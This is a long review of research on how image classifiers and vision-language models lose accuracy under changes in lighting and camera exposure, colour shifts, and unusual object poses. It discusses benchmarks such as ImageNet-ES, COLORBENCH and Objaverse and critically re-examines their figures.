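Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES in 2024 to test the effects of lighting and camera settings together. In a dark room, they showed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-category subset of ImageNet, on a large screen and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. They photographed each of the 1,000 pictures in the test half five times under each light with automatic exposure, and once at each of 27 manual settings, which combine three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

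A ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures. With automatic exposure, it scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Turning the lamps off therefore accounts for 4.4 points of a loss of more than 50, and it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points across the models compared. Camera settings mattered far more. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at the five best manual settings and 4.5% at the five worst.

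When the team kept the camera at one manual setting, switching the lamps changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points, depending on the setting and the model. That fits the robot experiment, since a camera with fixed settings can't compensate for a change in lighting.

A screen gives off its own light, which limits how much lamps can change its appearance. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures for ImageNet-ES-Diverse on A4 plastic banners. They lit the banners with two lamps in six combinations that varied in brightness and direction, and kept the 27 manual camera settings and five automatic shots, for 192,000 photographs in all. They left out the combination with both lamps off because the prints looked black in the photographs.

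The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 12 models tested, all from 2023 or earlier. "Manual" is the average over the 27 settings, many of which badly over- or underexpose the image.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, more training data and heavy editing in training | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
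| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

On the printed pictures with automatic exposure, accuracy falls by an average of 56.5 points. It falls less for the largest models, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, which were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, but even DINOv2-g loses 32 points.

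*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for each lamp setting, and its figures are evidence against attributing these losses mainly to lighting. Its CLIP model scored 87.6% on the original images and, with automatic exposure, between 34.9% and 39.4% under the six lights. The choice of light therefore changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while accuracy fell by at least 48 points under every light. Something common to all six settings, such as the printing, the camera or its exposure, caused most of the loss.

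Baek and colleagues suspected that exposure was part of the problem, and in 2025 they introduced Lens, a method that photographs the scene at many manual settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident, measured by maximum softmax probability. Newer detection scores such as ViM were worse at choosing the picture. In the 2024 experiments, ViM had rated many pictures as familiar at settings where the classifier got almost everything wrong. On the printed pictures, Lens raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 59.8%. Baek and colleagues concluded that automatic exposure, which manufacturers tune for human viewers, works poorly for classifiers.

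### Photographing the prints again

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested whether these results depend on how the prints were made and photographed. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 source pictures, printed them on vinyl, and photographed the prints in a dark room under one studio light at five levels, from 1% to 100% of its power. They took three automatic shots of each print per light level, and also photographed each print with the same 27 manual settings as before.

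They did this in four set-ups. In the first, they followed the published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse as closely as they could, printing each pixel of the source as one dot at 600 dots per inch. A typical picture 500 pixels wide is then about 2 centimetres wide in the middle of a white page. The second set-up zooms in on the same small print. The third enlarges the print to about 13 centimetres, and the fourth enlarges it and zooms in.

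The figures are percentages averaged over 12 models. "Best fixed" is the single manual setting that performed best overall, and "best per picture" uses the best setting for each combination of picture, light and model.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed | Best per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
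| Small print, zoomed | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

Enlarging the print, with the light and camera unchanged, raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points. Zooming in on the small print raised it by 7. Light levels, which were the same in all four set-ups, can't explain these differences. A small print photographed from a distance loses detail, and a benchmark built from such photographs will count the resulting errors as failures under changed lighting.

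In the last set-up, lighting can explain only a small loss of accuracy. These models averaged 90.7% on the originals of all 1,000 pictures. If the 20 pictures are typical, printing, lighting and the camera together lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, even though the lamp ranged from 1% to full power. This estimate is rough because each of the 20 pictures accounts for 5 points of a model's accuracy, and because automatic exposure was compensating for the lamp.

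DINOv2-g's lead over ResNet-50 also depended on print size. It was 69 points on the small prints (89.0% against 20.0%) and 24 on the large, zoomed ones (95.0% against 71.3%). Much of the larger model's apparent advantage in handling light may therefore come from recognising small, blurry pictures better.

Lens also lost its advantage over automatic exposure, which it beat by 21 points on the released pictures but trailed slightly in all four new set-ups. A related method by Im and colleagues combines CLIP's votes on photographs taken at five selected settings. It reached 67.3% on the released ImageNet-ES-Diverse, but they tested it only on that benchmark and on ImageNet-ES, so it may benefit from the same peculiarity.

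Choosing the best setting for each picture still gains 8 to 25 points over automatic exposure in the new set-ups, and Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that better camera control could help. But some of the gain must be luck, because the choice uses the correct answer, and a classifier that switches between two categories will probably be right at least once in 27 tries.

It isn't clear why the released pictures are so much harder than the small prints that imitate them. Yuan and colleagues describe the released automatic shots as darker and blurrier, and suggest four causes: the printing, the part of the frame the camera used to set the exposure, the lighting and the camera itself. If white paper fills most of the frame, the camera may lower the exposure to suit the paper, leaving the small picture in the middle too dark.

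The released pictures suggest that exposure is part of the cause. One fixed manual setting scored 23 points higher than automatic exposure on the same banners under the same lamps, so neither print quality nor lighting can explain the gap. A white page alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, because automatic exposure came within about a point of the best fixed setting in the new small-print set-up, where the page was also mostly white. The two teams used different cameras, which may measure a frame differently.

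Yuan and colleagues could not physically reproduce the original lighting, and the full protocol for the original prints isn't public. Different lighting may therefore explain some of the 25-point gap between the released pictures and the new small prints. It can't explain the further 34-point gap between the small prints and the large, zoomed ones.

They also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, against black cloth. Each was lit in three ways, with weak reflected light, light from the front and light from behind, so this test does vary the light's direction. Average accuracy was 62.5% with automatic exposure, 51.4% with Lens and 97.9% with the best setting for each picture. Each recognition model classified only 12 combinations of object and light, so a single answer changes its accuracy by more than 8 points. The study doesn't include a score for the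 same objects in ordinary light, so it isn't possible to calculate how much the lighting reduced accuracy. The results do suggest that Lens's failure to beat automatic exposure isn't limited to prints.

### Training on varied light

If a classifier fails in unfamiliar light, an obvious remedy is to put more kinds of light into its training. In 2024, Baek and colleagues compared artificial edits with real photographs for this purpose. They trained a ResNet-50 further on ordinary pictures, with several additions:

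| Addition to training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic colour and tone edits | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic and heavy edits | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Photographs of the screen, no colour or tone edits | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Training on heavily edited pictures improved accuracy on edited test pictures and slightly reduced it on photographed ones. Training on photographs of the screen raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6 points and barely changed it on ImageNet-C. The training and test photographs showed different pictures at mostly different camera settings, but they were taken in the same room with the same screen and camera, so some of the gain may not carry over to another room.

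Editing images at test time did no better. Im and colleagues tested seven methods that adapt CLIP or its predictions to each new image by comparing altered copies of that image. When they added changes in brightness, hue and saturation to the copies, all seven methods became less accurate on the ImageNet-ES photos taken with automatic camera settings.

Zhu and colleagues took a different approach in 2026. Training usually encourages a network to ignore the light, whereas theirs also has to represent it. They used contrastive learning, in which a network learns without category labels to give similar lists of numbers to pictures of the same thing and different lists to other pictures. Here "the same thing" is nearly the same position in the simulated house, whatever the light. They reserved one-eighth of the list for a second task, which is to give similar numbers to pictures taken under the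 same light. Training minimises

L = L_content + α × L_light,

where α sets the weight of the lighting task, and α = 1 worked best.

To test the result, they froze the network and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy was 21.7%, against 20.2% for a network trained on the same rendered pictures without the lighting task. Both figures are low, presumably because the networks had learned from a simulated house. Accuracy was 21.9% when another eighth of the list served both tasks, but fell to 19.4% when half of the list was given to lighting, so the lighting task helped only when it had a small share of the list.

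The gain also depended on realistic lighting. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lighting with edits of brightness, contrast and colour, the gain shrank to about half a point, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

A gain of 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures shows that the network learned somewhat more useful features, but not that it loses less accuracy when the light changes, because ImageNet's test pictures have much the same light as the pictures used to train the final layer. The closest test of that used ExDark, Loh and Chan's collection of low-light photographs. On its objects, the full list scored 28.9% with the lighting task and 28.7% without, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The content part of the list alone scored slightly higher, at 29.9%.

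## Changes in colour

Lighting, image editing and paint can each change the colour of a mug in a picture. Coloured light, or a camera that misjudges the light, puts a colour cast over the whole picture. Editing software can rotate all the hues, so that yellows become blues and greens become magentas. Paint changes only the mug. The object is still a mug in all three cases, but each change alters the image differently, so a classifier may recognise the mug after one change but not another.

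Take a mustard mug in front of a grey wall, beside a green leaf:

| Change | Mug | Wall | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (204, 153, 51) | (128, 128, 128) | (51, 153, 51) |
| Lamp with half the blue | (204, 153, 26) | (128, 128, 64) | (51, 153, 26) |
| All hues rotated by 180 degrees | (51, 102, 204) | (128, 128, 128) | (153, 51, 153) |
| Mug painted blue | (51, 102, 204) | (128, 128, 128) | (51, 153, 51) |

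The cast tints the grey wall yellow, which suggests that the lamp has changed. The rotation does not change the wall, because grey has no hue to rotate, but it turns the leaf magenta. The last row could be an ordinary photograph of a blue mug.

### Hue, saturation and value

To rotate hues, researchers usually convert red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. Saturation measures colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the purest colour. Value is the largest of the three original numbers. For the mustard pixel, a 180-degree rotation works like this:

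1. The largest number is 204 and the smallest is 51, so the value is 204 and the saturation is (204 − 51)/204 = 0.75.
2. Red is the largest, so the hue is 60 × (green − blue)/(largest − smallest) = 60 × 102/153 = 40 degrees, between red and yellow.
3. Adding 180 gives 220 degrees, between cyan and blue.
4. At 220 degrees, blue is the largest number, red is the smallest, and green is a third of the way up from the smallest to the largest. With the same value and saturation as before, the pixel is (51, 102, 204).

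Rotating the pixel's hue from mustard to blue leaves its value unchanged but makes it look darker. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) converts colours to grey with the formula 0.29R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which gives 155 for the mustard and 98 for the blue. A mustard flower against a sky of that blue is therefore lighter than the sky before the rotation and darker than it afterwards. Such reversals of light and dark may cause some of the accuracy loss that classifiers show under hue rotation.

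### White-balance errors

In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated white-balance errors in ImageNet's validation pictures to measure their effect on accuracy. They excluded 899 greyscale pictures and made ten versions of each of the rest, combining five white-balance settings with two camera finishing styles, for a total of 491,010 pictures. The top-1 accuracy of six networks from 2012 to 2015 fell by between 10.2 points (VGG-19) and 11.2 points (AlexNet).

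Older and newer networks lose nearly the same number of percentage points of accuracy, but the newer ones start higher, so they lose a smaller share of their correct answers. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 started at the 56.5% and 76.1% accuracy reported with ImageNet-C, AlexNet lost about 20% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 about 15%.

The average probably understates the effect of a bad colour cast. Afifi and Brown note that one of the five settings usually looks close to the correct one. If two of the ten versions did no harm, the other eight would have lowered accuracy by roughly 13 to 14 points on average.

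Multiplying the saved colours isn't enough to imitate the error. A camera applies white balance to the sensor's raw numbers and only then adjusts saturation, contrast and particular colours, in steps that don't simply scale each channel. Afifi and Brown therefore started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other renderings of the same raw data. For each rendering, they fitted a formula that predicts the new colours from nine quantities:

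R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B².

The products let the change in one channel depend on the others, so two surfaces with the same amount of red can shift by different amounts. For each ImageNet picture, the program then found photographs with a similar mix of colours and averaged their formulas, giving the closest matches the most weight.

Ordinary colour augmentation uses no such model of a camera. It scales the colour channels or shifts the hues of training pictures at random, which can produce green skin or purple grass. Afifi and Brown argue that these edits look little like real white-balance errors, so training with them may not prepare a classifier for an orange-lit kitchen. They propose either correcting each picture before classification or adding imitated errors to the training pictures. Both methods improved results on smaller datasets, but one test used colour casts made by the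 same method as those in the training pictures, which they acknowledge is not ideal. The ImageNet casts are also imitations, so the loss of 10 to 11 points is an estimate of the effect of a real camera error.

### Searching for the most harmful colours

Hosseini and Poovendran searched for colour changes that would make a classifier mislabel each picture. Their program randomly shifts the hue and saturation of a whole CIFAR-10 picture, keeps the value (brightness) fixed, and stops when the classifier's output changes or after 1,000 attempts. The first attempt changes only the hue. Later attempts allow increasingly large changes in saturation, so the program tends to find a mild change if one works. A VGG16 network's accuracy fell from 93.6% on the original pictures to 5.7% after this search.

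The first attempt, a single random hue shift, changed the answer on just over 14% of the pictures. A random shift thus lowers accuracy by about 14 points at most, while the search lowers it by 88. The difference comes from the number of attempts. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer under 99% of all possible shifts of a picture. The chance that 1,000 random attempts all miss the harmful 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the picture will almost certainly count as a failure in the search.

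The figure obtained by searching for colour shifts matters if someone is choosing colours to fool the classifier, but it is a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail in a room with unusual lighting. Its validity also depends on people still recognising the object after every shift, even those that leave the picture nearly grey or garishly bright. Hosseini and Poovendran judged that people would, but reported no experiment with human viewers.

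A network trained on tiny adversarial pixel changes did little better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on randomly colour-shifted pictures helped much more. It lowered ordinary accuracy to 89.9%, but the network still got 69.1% right after the search.

### Hue rotation across nine networks

A tester can measure an average instead of a worst case by rotating every picture by the same set of angles. In September 2026, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki did this in *The Shape of Events* with ImageNet pictures and nine ResNet-34 networks, each trained differently, using ten angles from 0 to 324 degrees in steps of 36.

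Five of the nine networks learned partly or wholly from a "teacher", another network whose answers they had to match. For two of those five, the teacher's input came from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness but not colour. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent for these two and for the four networks without a teacher. The figures for rotated pictures are averages over the nine non-zero angles, calculated from the paper's averages over all ten angles.

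| Training | Ordinary | Rotated hues | Loss | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 60.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| With random noise | 74.4 | 61.3 | 13.1 | 63.3 |
| With extra pictures in altered styles | 72.2 | 61.2 | 11.0 | 62.5 |
| On tiny adversarial pixel changes | 66.0 | 48.9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 64.9 | 4.8 | 64.6 |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5 | 52.3 | 1.2 | 52.6 |

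Kihara and colleagues' curves show the standard network's accuracy dropping sharply at some angles of rotation, while the accuracy of the networks with an event-camera teacher stays nearly constant at every angle. A small loss of accuracy isn't enough to make a good classifier. The network in the last row loses only 1.2 points, but it is less accurate on ordinary pictures than the standard network is on rotated ones.

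The standard network loses 11.5 points on greyscale pictures and about two points more on pictures with wrong colours. Most of the loss on wrongly coloured pictures may therefore come from losing useful colour information, with a smaller part due to the wrong colours misleading the network. But fewer than 2% of ImageNet's validation pictures are grey, so some of the greyscale loss may come from unfamiliarity.

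Kihara and colleagues found that networks with a stronger preference for shape over texture did not necessarily handle colour changes much better. They measured this preference with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, like the cat with an elephant's skin. Of the nine networks, the adversarially trained one had the strongest preference for shape, but also the largest loss under hue rotation. They suggest that discouraging the use of fine texture may have strengthened the network's reliance on colour. The network trained with extra pictures in altered styles also preferred shape much more often than the standard one, but its average on hue-rotated pictures was less than a point higher.

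ResNet-34 is small by 2026 standards, and better training helped it only slightly. With a longer, modern training procedure, it scored 75.9% on ordinary pictures and 64.0% on rotated ones, a loss of 12 points.

### Recolouring the object or its surroundings

Rotating every hue doesn't show whether the colour of the object or of its surroundings caused an error. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COLORBENCH*, recolour the two separately. Their benchmark is for vision-language models. Starting from an existing set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, they kept those whose answers don't depend on colour. They then shifted the hues by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in one of three areas:

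- the whole picture
- the segment that the question is about
- the largest segment that has nothing to do with the question.

Each original picture has nine recoloured versions. After people removed unnatural or barely visible changes, 493 originals remained. A model gets credit for an original only if it answers correctly on that picture and on every recoloured version.

The best of 32 models, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 86.2%. Gemini-2-flash scored 70.7%, GPT-4o 46.2%, and the smallest model 38.7%. Larger models generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

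These scores can't be compared directly with the accuracies in the table above. GPT-4o made at least one mistake on 53.8% of the originals. It answered 94.6% of all the questions correctly if it made exactly one mistake on each of those originals, but only 46.2% if it got all ten versions wrong, in which case recolouring had nothing to do with its errors. The questions also go beyond naming objects, so a model may recognise everything in the picture and still answer wrongly.

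GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% and Gemini-2-flash's to 73.6% when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The pictures were the same, so GPT-4o must have been able to get the information it needed from them in many of the cases it had failed. Liang and colleagues had expected a test of colour changes to depend mainly on the part of the model that processes the picture. They suggest that reasoning makes the model more confident in correct answers.

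### Purple lemons

Objects that really have an unusual colour are harder to collect. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (July 2026), Gare, Shi and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy on fruit fell from 81.0% on a standard test set to 51.3% on a set of colour variants. They attribute the 30-point fall to "color shift alone".

This was zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches each picture to a list of category names without training on the dataset. The CLIP version tested has a ResNet-50 image network and is far from the strongest. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 55.3%, compared with 70.1% for the CLIP model in the IS-OOD study.

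To build the colour-variant set, Gare and colleagues combined 37 fruit and vegetable categories with nine colours, which gave 333 phrases such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". They collected 20 web pictures for each phrase and removed irrelevant results by hand. The final set has 6,050 of a possible 6,660 pictures, so they removed at most about 9%.

The remaining pictures may differ from the standard test pictures in more than colour. The paper's examples include a yellow aubergine, which is rare but natural, but also sketches, drawings and artificially coloured blue and purple lemons. A drawing of a purple lemon also differs from a photograph of a yellow one in outline, texture and background. The standard test pictures came from a different collection, so even the ordinary photographs in the two sets may differ in setting and framing. The labels may be less reliable too. If orange was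 one of the nine colours, for instance, a search for "orange lemon" could easily return pictures of both fruits together.

The set includes ordinary colours, which makes it easier. If each category has one usual colour, 37 of the 333 phrases describe fruit in its usual colour. If CLIP scored 81% on those, its accuracy on the rest would be about 47.5%.

The ordinary colours could also serve as a control. "Yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" went through the same search and manual check, so comparing them would remove the difference between collections. Comparing only photographs would also remove most of the difference in style. Gare and colleagues report a single score for all colours combined, so it is unknown how many of the 30 points are due to colour.

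Colour seems to cause some of the errors. In the paper's tests, CLIP often chose a category that matched the colour, and tended towards "lemon" for the yellow aubergine. The paper's method, which adds descriptive words chosen by comparing them with pictures, raised accuracy to 85.6% on the standard set and 55.1% on the variants, but the gap between the two stayed as wide as before. Replacing colour words by hand, such as changing "yellow" to "purple" for a lemon, brought only small gains.

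### When colour is evidence

A classifier that mistakes a yellow aubergine for a lemon may still have used the evidence sensibly. Suppose that 99% of the lemons in its training pictures are yellow and 1% of the aubergines are. If the two are equally common, and colour and shape are independent within each category, a yellow surface multiplies the odds in favour of lemon by 99. In a sharp picture, the shape might favour aubergine by 1,000 to 1, so aubergine would still be the better guess, by about 10 to 1. In a blurred picture, the shape might favour aubergine by only 10 to 1, and lemon would be the better guess by about the same margin. The sharp picture is therefore a fair test of over-reliance on colour, while an error on the blurred one shows only that the classifier learned what colour aubergines usually are.

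The fruit test pairs every category with every colour, so colour is almost no help in identifying the category. Even a classifier that gave colour and shape the best possible weights for ordinary fruit would lose some accuracy on this test.

People also use colour to recognise objects. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which people named objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in wrong colours. Colour helped with fruit and other natural objects that have a typical colour, but made little difference for manufactured objects such as airplanes.

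In 2020 they gave networks a test with the same three kinds of picture. For the wrong colours, they moved the green numbers into the red channel, the blue into the green and the red into the blue, which is the same as rotating every hue by 240 degrees. The difference between original and greyscale accuracy shows roughly how much colour helps, and the further drop to wrong colours shows the harm from misleading colour. They used a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on each dataset, with or without recoloured pictures. These are the results in percent for 200 kinds of bird and 102 kinds of flower:

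| Dataset and training | Original | Greyscale | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no recolouring | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Birds, random colour edits | 75.1 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| Birds, colour edits and switched channels | 71.5 | 45.4 | 69.9 |
| Flowers, no recolouring | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Flowers, random colour edits | 97.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Flowers, colour edits and switched channels | 97.2 | 85.4 | 96.2 |

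(The high scores for wrong colours in the rows with switched channels aren't results on unfamiliar colours, because those networks had trained on such pictures.)

Retraining helps to distinguish useful reliance on colour from over-reliance. For flowers, training with random colour edits cut the greyscale loss from 33 points to 19 and left ordinary accuracy unchanged, so the first network had relied on colour more than it needed to. For birds, each reduction in the greyscale loss came with lower ordinary accuracy, 6 points lower by the last row. Colour apparently provided information about birds that the network couldn't get as well from shape and pattern.

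Another check is to compare networks with people on the same pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested 20 people and a range of networks on 16 broad categories, such as airplane, knife and oven. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. In greyscale they kept 99.9% of their original accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92.4%, one with modern training 94.8%, and a CLIP model with a newer image network 98.4%. People hardly need colour for these categories, so the ResNet-50's loss is a better sign of over-reliance on colour than a loss on birds would be. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the researchers mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

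For medical pictures, a drop in performance on the same greyscale test can often mean that the network is using colour it needs. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five medical datasets and found that removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of them. They attribute this to the importance of colour in diagnosis, for example in pictures of skin and stained tissue. Training such a network to ignore colour might reduce the drop but make the network worse at diagnosis, much as the robot trained on random hues could no longer reliably pick the red ball over the blue one.

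## Changes in pose and viewpoint

Unlike recolouring a mug, turning it moves the handle in the picture and may hide it, depending on the kind of rotation. Rotation in the picture plane occurs when a photographer tilts the camera to one side. The parts of the scene keep their shapes and arrangement, and turning the picture back restores the original, except for any corners that fell outside the frame. Rotation in depth turns a different side of the object towards the camera, so some surfaces disappear, others come into view and the outline changes.

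A bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide is seen from far away at ground level. When it turns from a side view by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, its outline is 12 × cos θ + 2.5 × sin θ metres wide. The width is 12 metres at the start, 11.6 after 30 degrees, 8.2 after 60 and 2.5 after 90, when only the front or back shows. The visible width of the bus's side shrinks unevenly, by 0.2 metres in the first ten degrees and by 2.1 metres in the last ten. After 180 degrees, the outline is a mirror image of the first one, but the camera sees the other side of the bus.

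Developers can make in-plane rotations by turning photographs they already have. Rotation in depth reveals parts of an object that the original photograph doesn't show, such as the far side of a bus, and no simple edit can add them. Testing it therefore requires either a new photograph for each angle, as in NORB, or a 3D model rendered from different directions. Most studies of unusual poses use 3D models.

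### Random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 objects from ImageNet categories that are common in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, on a plain grey background. They tested Inception-v3, which scored 77.45% on ImageNet. It scored 83.23% on ordinary upright views of the objects, so it could recognise rendered objects. When they chose each object's rotation and position at random, thousands of times, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%.

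"Pose" in this experiment includes distance from the camera as well as rotation. The ordinary views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, while the random positions covered a range of 28 units, so the object looked smaller in most of the random pictures than in any of the ordinary ones. Alcorn and colleagues found that the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

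They repeated the test under bright, medium and dim light. For each object they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the three settings, and the median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. That is small, but accuracy was only about 3%, so dimming the light could not have lowered it much. The result shows that changing the light doesn't fix the network's failures on strange poses, but it doesn't show how much light matters when the pose is ordinary.

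In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) used a similar design on a much larger scale. They rendered about 47,000 objects in 12 random orientations each and asked several CLIP models to choose among about 1,200 category names. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network named 21.4% of the pictures correctly, and it named 43.9% of the objects correctly in at least one of their 12 orientations. The best model on single pictures, trained on two billion captioned images, scored 32.9% and 52.1% on the same two measures. Deitke and colleagues treat the second score as a stand-in for accuracy on a standard view, and conclude that performance falls dramatically when the view is unusual.

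Taking the best of 12 enlarges the gap, because it gives the model 12 chances per object. A model that was equally accurate on every pose could get the same scores as the ResNet-50 model. If it gave the right answer at random about half the time for 44% of the objects, and never for the rest, it would score about 21% on single pictures and 44% on the best of 12.

The best-of-12 score could also underestimate accuracy on objects in their usual pose. If the orientations are uniformly random, only 6.7% are within 30 degrees of upright, and about 44% of the objects have no such view among their 12. Rendering each object once in its usual pose would have given a direct comparison.

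### The effect of the angle

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared recognition of objects in upright and unusual poses. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright. They turned each object in steps of two degrees around three axes, in front of three backgrounds, and tested 38 networks. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower in the unusual poses. The loss ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points and was smallest for a large EfficientNet trained on ImageNet and 300 million other images.

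Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90 degrees, rather than 180. This may be because a quarter-turn can replace the long side of the bus with its narrow end, while a half-turn brings back the original outline, mirrored or upside down.

Abbas and Deny also compared rotating the object in depth with rotating it in the picture plane against an upright background, and with rotating the whole picture. For most networks, rotation in depth reduced accuracy only slightly more than rotating the object in the plane, so the loss can't be due only to parts of the object being hidden. The best networks were considerably more robust to both kinds of in-plane rotation than to rotation in depth. The large EfficientNet, which was trained on rotated pictures, was very robust to rotation of the whole picture but less so to rotation of the object alone.

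The backgrounds affected strong and weak networks differently. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright and lost accuracy when the background alone turned, which suggests they used it to guess the object. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, and better still on unusual poses when there was no natural background.

Accuracy fell further when changes were combined. For most networks, Abbas and Deny could predict accuracy on small, rotated objects by multiplying the accuracy on small objects by the accuracy on rotated ones. A network that is right on 80% of small objects and 60% of rotated ones should be right on about 48% of objects that are both. This helps explain the 3.09% in the 2018 experiment, which varied rotation, distance and position together.

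Real photographs gave a milder result. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects, and compared them with pictures of the same ten categories from ImageNet-v2. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Someone walking around a bench doesn't film it from underneath, so the videos contain few of the strangest views. The two sets also differ in more than viewpoint. (ObjectNet, a collection of household photographs, deliberately asked for unusual positions.)

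### People and networks on the same objects

Some of the pictures that the networks got wrong looked ambiguous. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark with its head out of sight looks like other sharks. To judge which mistakes show a weakness in the network, we need to know how people label the same pictures. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) collected people's answers in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

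They took 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories, such as a corkscrew, a cannon and a crib, and rendered each one without a background. They used the large EfficientNet from the earlier study to choose the poses. Each object has one upright picture and one rotated picture that EfficientNet recognised. For 45 of the 51 objects, there is also a rotated picture that it got wrong; it recognised the other six in all 180 random rotations. This makes 147 pictures in total.

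Every question offered two names, the right one and a wrong one. The wrong name was EfficientNet's own mistake or, where it had been right, usually its second choice. People and models took the same test, and the team left EfficientNet out of the comparison. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
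| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| SWAG, the best pure vision network | 100 | 70.1 |
| Average of five pure vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a network that recognised about 40% of the rotated objects and guessed the rest would match SWAG's 70.1%. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, perhaps partly because an answer that matched neither option counted as wrong.

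The rendering caused little of the loss, since the five vision networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when the team turned the objects by only 10 degrees. People with enough time missed almost nothing, so the rotated pictures contained the information needed to choose between the two names.

Gemini's result is the exception. Ollikka and colleagues caution that its developers may have trained it on more rotated objects, or even on the test objects themselves, since the 3D models were available online. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91%, so the gap of about one point between Gemini and people means little.

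### Did the choice of poses favour people?

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were included in the test because a neural network, EfficientNet, failed on them, which could put other networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues reply by pointing to the other half, which EfficientNet had recognised. People were nearly 100% correct on those pictures, while the five vision networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG, the best of them, scored 82%. This is a strong reply, because selecting pictures that one network recognised could favour other networks.

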